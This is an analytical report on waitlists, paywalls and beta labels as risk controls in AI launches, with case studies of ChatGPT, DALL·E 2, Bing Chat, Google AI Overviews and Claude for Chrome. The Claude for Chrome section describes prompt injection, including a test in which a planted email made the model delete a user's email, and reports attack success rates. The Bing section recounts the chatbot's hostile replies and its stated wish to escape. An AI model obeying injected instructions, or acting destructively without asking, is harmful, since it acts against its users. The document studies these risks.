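# Paywalls, waitlists and beta labels as risk controls in AI product launches

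## Access limits, release labels and the case for them

AI companies often release a new product to a small group first, usually paying subscribers or people from a waitlist, and then to larger groups over weeks or months. They call the product a "beta", an "experiment" or a "preview" while they collect complaints and fix faults. Companies tend to present this as caution. It can be, but the same launch can also let them sell an unfinished product and leave users to deal with its mistakes.

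A 2026 ChatGPT launch combined an access limit, a release label and a stated reason for starting small. On 15 May, OpenAI added a feature that reads a user's bank balances, transactions, investments and debts and answers questions about them. In *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI called the feature a preview and opened it only to US subscribers on its Pro plan. Pro then cost $100 or $200 a month, against $20 for the Plus plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI said it was starting small to "learn from real-world use, improve the experience, and expand thoughtfully". Plus subscribers got the feature on 25 June, 41 days after launch. OpenAI had also written that it hoped to reach everyone, which SiliconANGLE, in *OpenAI previews personal finance features in ChatGPT Pro* (2026), took as a hint that free accounts would follow. Free accounts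 got the feature on 2 October, 140 days after launch.

OpenAI used two separate controls here. The Pro rule was an access limit, which decides who may use a product. The word "preview" was a release label, which describes a product as unfinished but does not itself keep anyone out. OpenAI left the word out of its release notes for that day, and nobody gained or lost access as a result.

Each control also appears alone. On 14 May, one day before the finance launch, OpenAI released phone access to Codex, its coding agent, as a "preview" without a paywall, making it available on every plan, including free ones. In September it limited access to its new model GPT-6 Astra to a set of organisations with almost no label, saying only that the model was not yet generally available.

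### The vocabulary

A waitlist is a queue from which the company admits users at a rate it chooses. In an invitation system, the company, or sometimes an existing user, chooses who gets in. Google Cloud, Google's business computing arm, runs its "early access" stage this way and may ask testers to sign a confidentiality agreement. A paywall admits anyone who pays. Some companies offer verified access, which requires applicants to pass a check of their identity and purpose. At general availability, a product is open to all eligible customers on normal terms, though eligibility rules can still exclude whole countries or age groups. In a staged release, a company opens a product to successively larger groups, with time to learn in between.

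The labels are harder to define. "Beta" traditionally means a version that outsiders test before the maker considers it finished. "Experimental" implies even less commitment. Google reserves the right to swap one experimental model for another without notice, and does not promise that any will become stable products. "Research preview" suggests that a company is releasing something to study it, but OpenAI used the phrase in 2026 for automated agents aimed at businesses and schools, which were free until 6 May and chargeable afterwards, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*.

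OpenAI's release notes show that "beta" and "preview" have no fixed meaning. In September 2026 the company introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. For Enterprise customers this was a beta, off by default. Pro subscribers got dots on the same day without the label, so it can hardly have measured how finished the product was. ChatGPT Sites, a website builder, reached individual subscribers in a "public beta" that excluded the Free plan and Go, a subscription cheaper than Plus. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks, the "preview period" for Enterprise and university workspaces was a two-week notice period. The product stayed off during those weeks and would then switch on automatically unless an administrator had opted out.

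Google has the same problem across its divisions. Google Cloud intends previews for "test environments only" unless it states otherwise, offers no support commitments for them, and says they last about six months on average. But Google tells developers who build on its Gemini models that a preview model "may be used for production", meaning in a live product with real customers. Under an earlier version of that guidance, Google's *Experimental models*, all users could access experimental models, which were listed in a menu under "Preview". When the Gemini app moved two models from "experimental" to "preview" in May 2025, Google told 9to5Google (2025) that these were just name changes.

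Release labels also go in and out of use. Google Cloud (2014) dropped "preview" as confusing and adopted "alpha" and "beta". In *And then there were two* (2020), it dropped those labels and returned to "preview". GitHub (2024), the code-hosting company, also switched from "alpha" and "beta" to "preview". Under its definitions, a "public preview" may be open to everybody or may have a waitlist, so a reader cannot tell from the label whether access is limited. Descript, which makes AI editing software, acknowledges that its "beta" label can mean that the company is still monitoring performance, that the underlying technology is new, or that the feature works well but has not yet reached every platform.

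### Gmail's five-year beta

These practices predate AI products. Gmail opened in April 2004 as a beta and kept the label until 7 July 2009, by which time it had 53 languages, open sign-ups and large corporate customers. In *Gmail leaves beta, launches "Back to Beta" Labs feature* (2009), Coleman, the service's product director, reported some observers' view that "the very meaning of 'beta' is debatable". He also offered nostalgic users a setting that restored the grey label. The setting was a joke, but an instructive one, because the product was the same with or without the label.

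Google dropped the beta label from its apps after "five years of industry snickering and corporate complaining", according to International Business Times' *Gmail and other Google apps finally leave 'beta' after 5 years*. A spokesperson told Torrens, for *Google Apps Gets Serious, Drops Beta Tag* (2009), that the company's "unique definition" of beta amounted to products that met very high internal standards. Corporate buyers took the word to mean test software with bugs, so Google removed it to win them over, without needing to reach a technical milestone first. Google still uses the label for new Gmail features. Gmail's AI-powered Live search launched in beta on 30 June 2026, as Tate reported in *Google's Gmail Live AI feature is now available in beta*, and reached paying customers that October, according to Dent's *Gmail's Live AI search feature arrives for Google AI subscribers* (2026).

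### Who decides, and by what rule

These controls are informal. Apart from a paywall's price, they usually have no published criteria for admission. They also usually involve no outside check and no test that the product must pass before the next group gets in. For its finance launch, for example, OpenAI had worked with more than 50 finance professionals on an internal benchmark, on which the default model scored 79 out of 100. But OpenAI named no score that would open the feature to Plus subscribers and no error rate that would delay their access.

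Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that the field had no standards body for responsible release and no standard time frame for staged release. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) wrote that developers rarely if ever share how they reach release decisions. One exception came in July 2026, when OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 models in a short preview so that the US government could review security concerns, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026).

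The 2023 paper is best known for a scale of six levels of release:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases it in steps. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
3. Hosted: people use the model through the developer's own website or app.
4. Cloud or API access: other software can send requests to the model, and the developer can track and throttle them.
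5. Downloadable: people can run the model on their own machines, though the developer withholds some components, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: every component is public.

Solaiman treats gating, the decision to admit some people and refuse others, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, cloud or downloadable access. Gating works best with hosted and cloud access, where the developer can revoke access later. Once people can download a model, it can reach those the developer refused. Stability AI began with limited access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) leaked after 12 days. Most of the products relevant to this report are hosted, so their makers can enforce a limit. Release labels are not on the access scale because they do not change access.

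A system's position on the scale is still a poor guide to who ends up using it. Solaiman and colleagues separate availability, meaning whether a developer has released a system, from practical access, which depends on resources, ease of use and usefulness for the task. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was downloadable, but running it locally took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each. GPT-4's weights were secret, but anyone who could type into a chat window could use the model. By this reasoning, a well-designed free app can spread a capability further than an open download. A subscription price also limits practical access. Any eligible American could have bought Pro in May 2026, but many could not have afforded $100 a month. The paper counts cost as a deterrent to malicious users and a barrier to everyone else.

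### A simple model of harm

The arguments are easier to compare with a formula:

*expected harm = users × uses per user × chance of harm per use × severity*

Multiplying the first two terms gives exposure, the amount of use that could cause harm. Severity covers harm to everyone, including bystanders who never chose to use the product.

Waitlists, invitations and paywalls limit the number of users, and usage caps limit uses per user. Verified access is meant to reduce the chance of harm per use by turning away people with bad intentions or no relevant skill. A label is also meant to reduce that chance, since fewer wrong answers do damage if people read "beta" and double-check them. It might also lower the severity of harm if people trust the product with smaller sums. Staging is supposed to reduce both the chance and severity of harm over time, as the company fixes the problems it finds.

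A paywall can reduce harm by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of users, if those who remain use the product more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people would each use a product 20 times a month, and one use in 100,000 causes harm. That makes 2,000 harmful events a month. If a paywall admits only 500,000 keen users, who each use the product 100 times a month, harmful events fall to 500. The number of users has dropped by 95 per cent, but harm has dropped by 75 per cent. This can happen in practice because a company may sell heavier use along with access. In September 2026 OpenAI gave Plus subscribers up to three hours a day of its main voice model, and subscribers on the $200 plan unlimited use.

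The formula also counts harm over a period, so a limit by itself only postpones harm. When the company lifts the limit, exposure rises to what it would have been without it, and the lasting gain is whatever reduction the company has made in the last two terms in the meantime. People outside the limit may still be doing something risky. By OpenAI's count, more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets and investments when the finance preview opened. The Pro rule kept most of them from connecting their accounts, but they could still take financial advice from ChatGPT.

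### The five premises

The case for limits and labels as risk controls comes down to five claims, and a given launch may satisfy some and fail others.

1. **Exposure falls.** Fewer people use the product, and heavier use by those inside does not cancel the difference.
2. **The people inside are safer than average.** They are less likely than the general public to cause harm with the product or to suffer it. This is a claim about selection, and a price or a queue selects for money or patience, which may have little to do with safety.
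3. **The company learns in time.** It finds faults during the limited stage and fixes them before it widens access. For this to work, the faults must show up among the early users, and somebody must be willing to delay the next stage.
4. **People who see the label take more care.** They have to notice it, understand it and then behave differently.
5. **The company's own duties stay intact.** If a "beta" label or the contract behind it moves the losses to users, the company has less reason to prevent them.

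The third premise matters most in the long run, because without repairs a limit only delays accidents. Unlike the others, the fifth concerns incentives and fairness more than the number of accidents. It is still relevant to them, because a company that bears the consequences of its mistakes has a reason to look for those mistakes early.

### Other reasons for a slow launch

Companies have motives for these practices that are unrelated to safety, including managing computing capacity, raising revenue and gaining publicity. Each additional user adds to the demand for computing capacity, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, and heavy demand slows everybody's answers. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan, the only Pro plan with a faster service tier for GPT-6 Astra, and that restriction seems to be only a way to charge for speed. Google's stated reasons for releasing experimental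 models include gathering feedback and the chance to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google".

A waitlist created because a company is short of chips keeps out as many people as one of the same length created because the company is worried about its product. The motive probably does affect the timing of the next stage, since a company waiting for chips has reason to widen access when they arrive, whether or not it has fixed the faults by then.

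## How many people waitlists and invitations kept out, and for how long

The first premise is that access limits reduce exposure. Most of the well-known waitlists did keep people out, but the number they let in varied widely. OpenAI started its image generator DALL·E 2 with 200 people, while Microsoft let more than a million into the "limited preview" of Bing Chat, its search engine's chatbot, within two weeks.

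The table shows the number of days from each launch until the company stopped limiting who could join. General availability would be a poor end point because several of these products kept their preview or experimental labels after their waitlists ended. For example, Bing moved from "Limited Preview" to "Open Preview", and Google kept calling its chatbot Bard an experiment.

| Launch | Access limit | Company's stated reason | People let in | Days until the limit ended |
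|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 14 February 2019 | Only smaller versions public | Malicious use | Four research organisations had the full model | 264 |
| GPT-3 API, 11 June 2020 | Waitlist and review of each app | Misuse and unforeseeable consequences | Tens of thousands of developers | 525 |
| DALL·E 2, 6 April 2022 | Selected users, then a waitlist | Learning about misuse, improving filters | 200 at first, 1.5 million by the end | 175 |
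| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | None | Feedback (its reason for the preview) | 1 million in five days | 0 |
| Bing Chat, 7 February 2023 | Waitlist | To "test, learn, and improve" | Over 1 million in two weeks | 86 |
| Bard, 21 March 2023 | Waitlist, US and UK only | Feedback from more people | No figure in Google's launch posts | 50 |
| Sora, February 2024 | Selected testers | Safety testing | Safety testers and some artists | About 300, then subscribers only |
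| Sora 2 app, 30 September 2025 | Invitations, iPhones in the US and Canada | A social app for use with friends | Each new user could invite four more | Unclear; OpenAI closed Sora after 208 days |
| Codex on phones, 14 May 2026 | None | No limit to explain | Every plan, including free ones | 0 |
| ChatGPT personal finance, 15 May 2026 | Paywall, US only | To "learn from real-world use" | Pro subscribers, then Plus from day 41 | 140 |

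The waitlists got shorter with each launch from GPT-3 to Bard, but Sora and the finance feature don't fit that trend. The ten prominent launches are also not a random sample.

GPT-2 does not fit the table well, because OpenAI limited how capable a model people could get rather than how many people could use it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It released a version 8 per cent of the size, according to MIT Technology Review, and then two larger ones, all of which anyone could download.

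### Admission as a rate

A company can admit people from a waitlist faster or more slowly over time. The best-documented example is DALL·E 2. When OpenAI (2022) ended the waitlist, it said the first 200 users had been artists, researchers and other trusted people. On 18 May the company began adding up to 1,000 people a week, a rate at which admitting a million people would have taken about 19 years. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, wrote that OpenAI hoped to raise the rate as it learned more and gained "confidence in our safety system".

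On 20 July, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced that the company had improved its filters and would invite a million people "over the coming weeks". By 28 September, DALL·E 2 had 1.5 million users, a gain of roughly 150,000 a week. The waitlist had kept the service very small for 105 days, then let it grow about 150 times as fast for the remaining 70.

Limiting access reduced exposure less than the number of users suggests, because DALL-E's early users made many more images per person. They made more than 3 million in the first six weeks, or about 71,000 a day. While access was expanding slowly, a spokeswoman said that the number of people with access was in the "low thousands", according to Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. By late September there were several hundred times as many users, but they made only 28 times as many images, or 2 million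 a day. Price probably explains part of the gap. From July, users had to pay for images beyond a free monthly allowance, which was about 60 images after a more generous first month.

The number of people using DALL·E and the number of images they made each day both doubled in the 36 days after OpenAI removed the waitlist. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million people and 4 million images a day. This suggests the waitlist had still been keeping out people who wanted access, although DALL·E's growing fame could also explain the increase.

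Counting the people admitted is even less informative for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI rented to software developers, because each developer admitted could build an app for any number of customers. By March 2021, more than 300 apps used the model, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. OpenAI separately reviewed every app before it went live, asking who would use it and how freely they could generate text. OpenAI (2020) chose a private beta because it could not "anticipate all of the possible consequences of this technology". The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described a free beta of two months, but the waitlist lasted more than 17 months. One applicant reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Dall-e 2 wait-list question*, having waited seven months for GPT-3. When OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist,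 it credited better safeguards, including a content filter and its monitoring for misuse.

An invitation system gives the company less control than a waitlist over how quickly people get in. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches Sora app for AI video creation with TikTok-style features* (2025), each invitation to the Sora 2 app came with four more to give away. If 1,000 people start and everyone uses all four, the app has more than 1.3 million users after five rounds. How quickly that happens depends mostly on the users, unless the company stops honouring invitations. Invitations are a sensible way to fill a social network, where people want their friends around them, but they work poorly for keeping the number of users small.

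### How to jump the queue

When Microsoft opened the Bing Chat waitlist, it told applicants that they could move up the waitlist by making Bing their default search engine and installing the Bing app, according to Reuters' *How to get Microsoft's new AI-enhanced Bing* (2023). Windows Central's *How to sign up for the new Bing powered by ChatGPT* reported that Microsoft also supplied a one-click tool for changing the settings, though Microsoft did not say how much time this would save.

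Yusuf Mehdi, who ran consumer marketing at Microsoft, confirmed the policy a week after launch in a post that appears in BetaNews' *Microsoft shares an update about the waitlist for the new Bing*. He said the company was giving priority to people with Bing and Edge, its browser, as their defaults "to optimize the initial experience". The preview did not yet work in every browser, which gives this explanation some support, but a person can test a chatbot in Edge without making it their default. With "multiple millions" waiting by then, even a small advantage in the queue could have led many people to change their defaults.

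The rule did not select for careful users or keep the preview small. Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* reported that the company had admitted more than a million people from 169 countries after two weeks, while testers were still publicising the chatbot's faults. Later, some people got in as soon as they signed up. Microsoft told Goodwin that it was running tests which "may accelerate access" for some users (*The new Bing*). By the time the queue officially ended on 4 May, Microsoft had counted over half a billion chats in about 90 days, an average of more than 5 million a day. Nearly all of them took place during the limited preview.

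People could also get past the other waitlists without waiting their turn. After Platformer's reporter mused on Twitter about what to do with DALL·E 2, somebody at OpenAI "took pity" and sent an invitation.

### ChatGPT, a label without a limit

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", with no waitlist or invitations. OpenAI (2022) said it wanted to "get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". It warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and would sometimes follow harmful instructions. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called ChatGPT "very much a research release" in a thread that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced.

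The modest label also matched the company's expectations. OpenAI told its staff not to frame the event as a product launch, according to an article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. According to the same article, Altman released ChatGPT because he hoped to beat a competitor to market and wanted to see how ordinary people would use the company's AI. In a press account that Willison quoted, some employees bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million in five days. Many employees, including some in safety roles, had not realised it had launched.

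Estimates of how many users ChatGPT had after two months differ by a factor of three. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) reports that the investment bank UBS estimated 57 million users by the end of December, and Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) gives the bank's estimate of 100 million monthly users in January. UBS relied on Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic from outside. Willison, in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, put more trust in two people with inside knowledge, who said that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. Even this lower figure is 20 times the number of users DALL·E 2 had when its waitlist ended.

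OpenAI had an argument for launching ChatGPT without a waitlist. ChatGPT was closely related to models that developers had been using for some time, and the company said that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex had shaped its safeguards. On this view, the slow stage of the release had already happened with earlier models. That argument is reasonable for the model itself but less convincing for exposure, because a free chat window reached far more people than a tool for programmers ever had, and OpenAI's own staff did not expect that.

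A queue is useful against this kind of mistake. If OpenAI had capped the preview at its staff's highest guess, a bad forecast would have produced a long waiting list instead of 900,000 extra users in the first week. Instead, overloaded servers kept some people out some of the time, and OpenAI could not choose whom or when.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose that 10 million people want to use a product that will run for 1,000 days. If the company admits everyone on the first day, they have a total of 10 billion user-days of access. If it admits 100,000 people a day for 100 days, waits range from almost nothing to more than three months and average about 50 days. The waitlist therefore reduces access by 500 million user-days (10 million × 50), or 5 per cent of the total.

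For any queue that admits people at a steady rate, the calculation reduces to

*share of use avoided = length of queue ÷ (2 × life of product)*

The share of use that a queue avoids doesn't depend on the number of users. On the same assumption of a 1,000-day life, Bard's 50-day queue would have avoided 2.5 per cent of use, Bing's 4.3 per cent and GPT-3's about 26 per cent. DALL·E 2's queue would have avoided 14 per cent, more than its 175 days suggest, because almost everyone got in during the last 70 days, making the average wait about 140 days. All of these figures are probably too high, because they assume that every eventual user would have turned up on the first day, and most people hear about a product later than that.

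A delay before public release takes up a larger share of a product's life when the product is short-lived. OpenAI previewed Sora, its video generator, in February 2024 and opened it to paying subscribers that December, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024). A notice on the same page gives 26 April 2026 as the product's end date. The public was shut out for about 10 of Sora's 26 months, a much larger share than the same delay would take up for a chatbot that runs for a decade.

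The 5 per cent figure also treats every day as equally dangerous. Suppose instead that the product has a serious fault at launch and the company repairs it on day 100. An open launch would put a billion user-days through the faulty version, while the queue would allow half as many. For that fault, the queue cuts the harm by 50 per cent. If the company never repairs the fault, the saving falls back to 5 per cent. (An open launch might also expose the fault sooner, since more people would be running into it, and then the advantage shrinks.)

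Outside researchers can also use the time before a full release to study the risks. While OpenAI held back the full GPT-2, they studied how to detect machine-written text and how convincing readers found it. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that detectors were right in the low to mid 90s per cent of cases, and said a working system would probably need at least 99.9 per cent. Researchers had measured the problem but not solved it when OpenAI released the full model that November.

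### Leaks

Solaiman notes that people can get around gating by sharing a screen, sharing a login or passing on the model itself, but still counts it as a useful barrier because each of these takes some effort. Outsiders can't easily tell how many people share logins, since two friends on one account look much like one busy user.

People can also sell their invitations. Gmail invitations were sold on eBay in 2004, and in March 2025 sellers in China advertised codes for Manus, an AI agent that was then open only by invitation. Resale doesn't let in more people than the company planned for, because each code still admits one person, though some codes that would have gone unused may get used. It has a larger effect on who gets in. A code meant for a tester or a friend goes to whoever will pay for it, and any judgement the company made about the original recipient doesn't apply to the buyer.

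A company can recover from a leak if it runs the product on its own servers. In November 2024, artists with early access to Sora opened it to the public to protest how OpenAI was treating its testers. OpenAI stopped the rollout, Quartz reported, and released Sora to subscribers about two weeks later.

In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and it gave the weights to those it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model without Meta's approval. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked almost as quickly the year before.

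Weights don't always leak, though. Four research organisations were studying the full GPT-2 by August 2019, and OpenAI knew of no public release of a model that size. It had given a few partners access and had drawn up a legal agreement for sharing models. Meta had a much larger group of applicants, any one of whom could publish the files.

### When people can go elsewhere

A waitlist does less good if the people on it use a competitor's product instead. This happened at least partly with DALL·E 2. In June 2022, when OpenAI was still admitting about 1,000 people a week, anyone could use an outside developer's miniature imitation, according to Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022). People used it for jokes such as Pikachu as a pug. The imitation was a poor substitute for anyone who wanted a convincing fake photograph, so OpenAI's waitlist still limited what people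 could make. It limited them much less after August, when Stability AI officially released the weights of Stable Diffusion.

When a developer holds back a model, competitors don't always rush to release their own, as the case of GPT-2 shows. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases, and the start-up AI21 Labs had published only a small version of its own text generator. This restraint lasted for months, but by the time of OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, other developers had put out larger models. OpenAI said it was completing its original plan partly to give the field a full test case of staged release.

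Companies had less patience for waitlists once chatbots had become a business. Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot*, described Google as scrambling to catch up with Microsoft. Google ended its waitlist six days after Microsoft did. The timing may be a coincidence, as Google made the announcement at its annual developer conference, but rivalry gives companies a reason to keep waitlists short.

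If 60 per cent of the people waiting use an equally risky rival in the meantime, the waitlist avoids 200 million user-days instead of the 500 million calculated earlier, or 2 per cent of the total. The actual share who switch has to be measured and will differ by product. The loss also depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants to write spam can use any capable model, so one company's waitlist achieves little once other companies' models are available. But a fault in how ChatGPT reads linked bank accounts can only affect people who have linked an account to ChatGPT, so keeping them out for 140 days protects them from it during that time, whatever other companies sell.

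## What a limited release reveals before a wide one

As the earlier example showed, a queue prevents much more harm if the company repairs faults while people are still waiting. The third premise is that the company does so. Whether this holds depends first on how many uses it takes for a fault to show up.

### How many uses it takes to find a fault

Suppose a fault turns up in a fraction *p* of uses. One use avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n independent uses all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. That gives

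*chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 39 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a pilot of 1,000 people who each use the product 50 times. If the company doesn't see the fault in the pilot, opens the product to everybody and gets 100 million uses, it should expect about 1,000 cases.

For a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs with probability p per use, a pilot needs about 3 ÷ p uses. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, the pilot needs about 300,000, which will include three cases on average. Three cases do little harm if the fault is a wrong restaurant address but serious harm if it empties somebody's bank account, so a company can't just wait for users to find the gravest faults.

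A fault that never appears in a pilot may still occur thousands of times after a wide release. If 50,000 uses pass without a case, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault occurs in fewer than about 6 uses in 100,000. At that upper limit, 100 million uses would produce about 6,000 cases.

Even these figures assume that testers report everything. If only one case in ten reaches the company, its chance of learning about the fault during the pilot drops from 39 per cent to about 5 per cent. The formula also assumes that testers use the product as the public later will, and choosing them at random helps with that. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, said the company chose users for new features purely at random because "otherwise we would introduce biases" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). The original Bing Chat waitlist was less random, since it favoured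 people who changed their default browser.

### Bing Chat and the complaint from India

In April 2023, Microsoft described the Bing waitlist as a way to learn how people used and misused the chatbot, so that it could deal with problems "before broader release". Almost as soon as the limited release began, it found that the chatbot's replies could become hostile or very odd in long conversations. In the best-known exchange, according to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), the chatbot declared its love to Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, and said it wanted to escape from the search engine.

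After a week of testing, Microsoft traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions (*The new Bing & Edge*). It thought long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. On 17 February (date from OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023), ten days after launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 a day. Many testers asked for longer chats, and within a week Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60. By 1 June they were 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

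This is decent evidence for the premise. Early users exposed a fault, and the company had a crude but sensible fix in place within ten days. But the preview was hardly small. Days after imposing the cap, Microsoft announced that it had admitted more than a million people.

Microsoft may not have needed that many users to find the problems that arose in long chats. It said that such long and intricate chats were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that these things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But about 1 per cent of chats in the preview ran to 50 messages or more, so 300 lab conversations with the same mix of lengths would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that long. Microsoft didn't have the 1 per cent figure before launch, and early enthusiasts may chat for longer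 than most people. Still, the lab seems to have lacked people who would keep talking to a chatbot for an hour, and a company can ask its testers to do that.

A smaller test had apparently already revealed the same behaviour. Microsoft had been testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Another user wanted the chatbot removed or completely fixed. According to Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, the customer service representative asked whether this was a Bing issue. After the American launch, Parakhin said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

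Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that Gupta's replies were authentic, and Microsoft said the Indian test used earlier models. If the complaint was genuine, the pilot was big enough to reveal the fault, but nobody who could fix it had read the forum.

### A year of Google's AI answers

Google's test was far larger. In May 2023 it began offering AI-written answers above its search results to people who signed up through Search Labs, its site for experiments. Withorn's *Google SGE* notes that people who signed up gave Google the right to collect and analyse their searches. Google released the feature to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024 as AI Overviews. By then, people had used it billions of times in the experiment, according to Google's *Generative AI in Search*. A billion uses would almost certainly reveal a fault that occurs once in 100 million uses.

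The test revealed faults. In August 2023, Gizmodo reported on an objectionable answer to a search for "benefits of slavery" and simpler mistakes, such as a price of $129.87 for a Toblerone bar that cost $2.38. That September, Google made what it called targeted improvements for searches with a false or offensive premise, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out Updates To The Search Generative Experience Including Algorithm Improvements* (2023). Before the general release, Google also removed some scam sites from the answers, according to BGR, and began showing answers to some people who had never signed up, according to Schwartz's *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface*.

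Then hundreds of millions of people got access. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that within days, users were sharing a pizza recipe that included glue and an answer that recommended eating one rock per day.

Before launching its AI search summaries, Google had people try to make the feature fail, tested it on samples of typical searches and ran it on part of its live traffic. *AI Overviews*, the company's account of the errors that followed, says none of this was equivalent to "having millions of people using the feature with many novel searches". According to Google, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat until screenshots of the answer spread. Hardly any serious web pages discuss the question, so the system relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google also said that some searches seemed designed to produce errors and that many of the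 screenshots shared online were fake.

That is a fair point about this particular question. A fault that testers almost never trigger can become common once it is famous, because people go looking for it, and no pilot reproduces that. The point is less convincing as a defence of the whole launch, because a question about how many rocks to eat has a false premise, and Google had been working on false premises eight months earlier. The company also introduced a new Gemini model for the general release, so some of the year's testing probably applied to an older version.

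Google made more than a dozen technical changes in the weeks after launch. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, limited satire and used fewer forum posts that might give misleading advice. None of these changes seems to have required hundreds of millions of users, though without them Google may not have known which to make first.

The company also said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. At that rate, 100 million different queries would produce at most about 14 violations. But the figure covers harmful or obscene answers, so an answer can be wrong without being counted, and a query counts once even if a million people type it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found a much more common problem. In March and April 2026, the cited pages did not support 11.0 per cent of the claims in the answers. An unsupported claim may still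 be true, but at that rate, checking ten claims gives about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one that is unsupported. A pilot is very likely to reveal a fault this common, and the company has to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Claude for Chrome and its hired attackers

In August 2025 Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets its AI model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Its main danger is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email to make the model act against the user's wishes. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email said that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's email without asking.

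The pilot began with 1,000 subscribers to the expensive Max plan, according to *Anthropic Pilots Claude for Chrome with Safety Controls*. Ordinary use is a poor test of the product's resistance to attack at that scale, because criminals have little reason to target so few people. Anthropic instead had security researchers and automated systems attack the product. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the first results, Anthropic published more that November, and the latest are in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (Anthropic, 2026).

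| Test | Model | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 attacks in 29 scenarios | Claude at launch | None | 23.6% |
| Same test | Claude at launch | Launch safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025: automated attacker, 100 tries per environment | Opus 4.5 | Launch safeguards | 7.6% |
| Same test | Opus 4.5 | Improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| 2026: stronger attacks from professionals | Opus 4.5 | Best available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
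| Same test | Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Same test | Opus 5 | 2026 safeguards | 0% |
| Same test | Fable 5 | 2026 safeguards | 0.3% |

The first three months or so of the pilot seem to have led to real fixes. In the November test, new safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on an older model, Sonnet 4, from 10.7 to 2.0 per cent, so the improvement did not come only from replacing the model. Anthropic said the results informed its decision to rename the research preview a beta and open it to all Max subscribers. It also said that a success rate of 1 per cent "still represents meaningful risk".

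The 16.7 per cent in the 2026 test is more worrying. It is the rate at which attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of the previous November, a combination that had looked much safer when Anthropic widened access. The rate was higher because the attackers had got better, which means the people admitted in November were relying on defences that a more skilled attacker could have beaten about one time in six.

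Anthropic retired its original test after no attack in it succeeded against its newest models. This was sensible, because a test that every model passes can't show which one is safer. Anthropic's figures still depend heavily on the choice of attack. According to an Anthropic help page, attacks combining techniques already known to work succeeded against Opus 4.8 less than 0.08 per cent of the time.

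These are also rates per attack, and the rate per use depends on how often people encounter attacks. If one browser task in 10,000 involved hidden instructions (an invented figure), a success rate of 1.4 per cent would mean 140 hijackings per 100 million tasks, and 16.7 per cent would mean 1,670.

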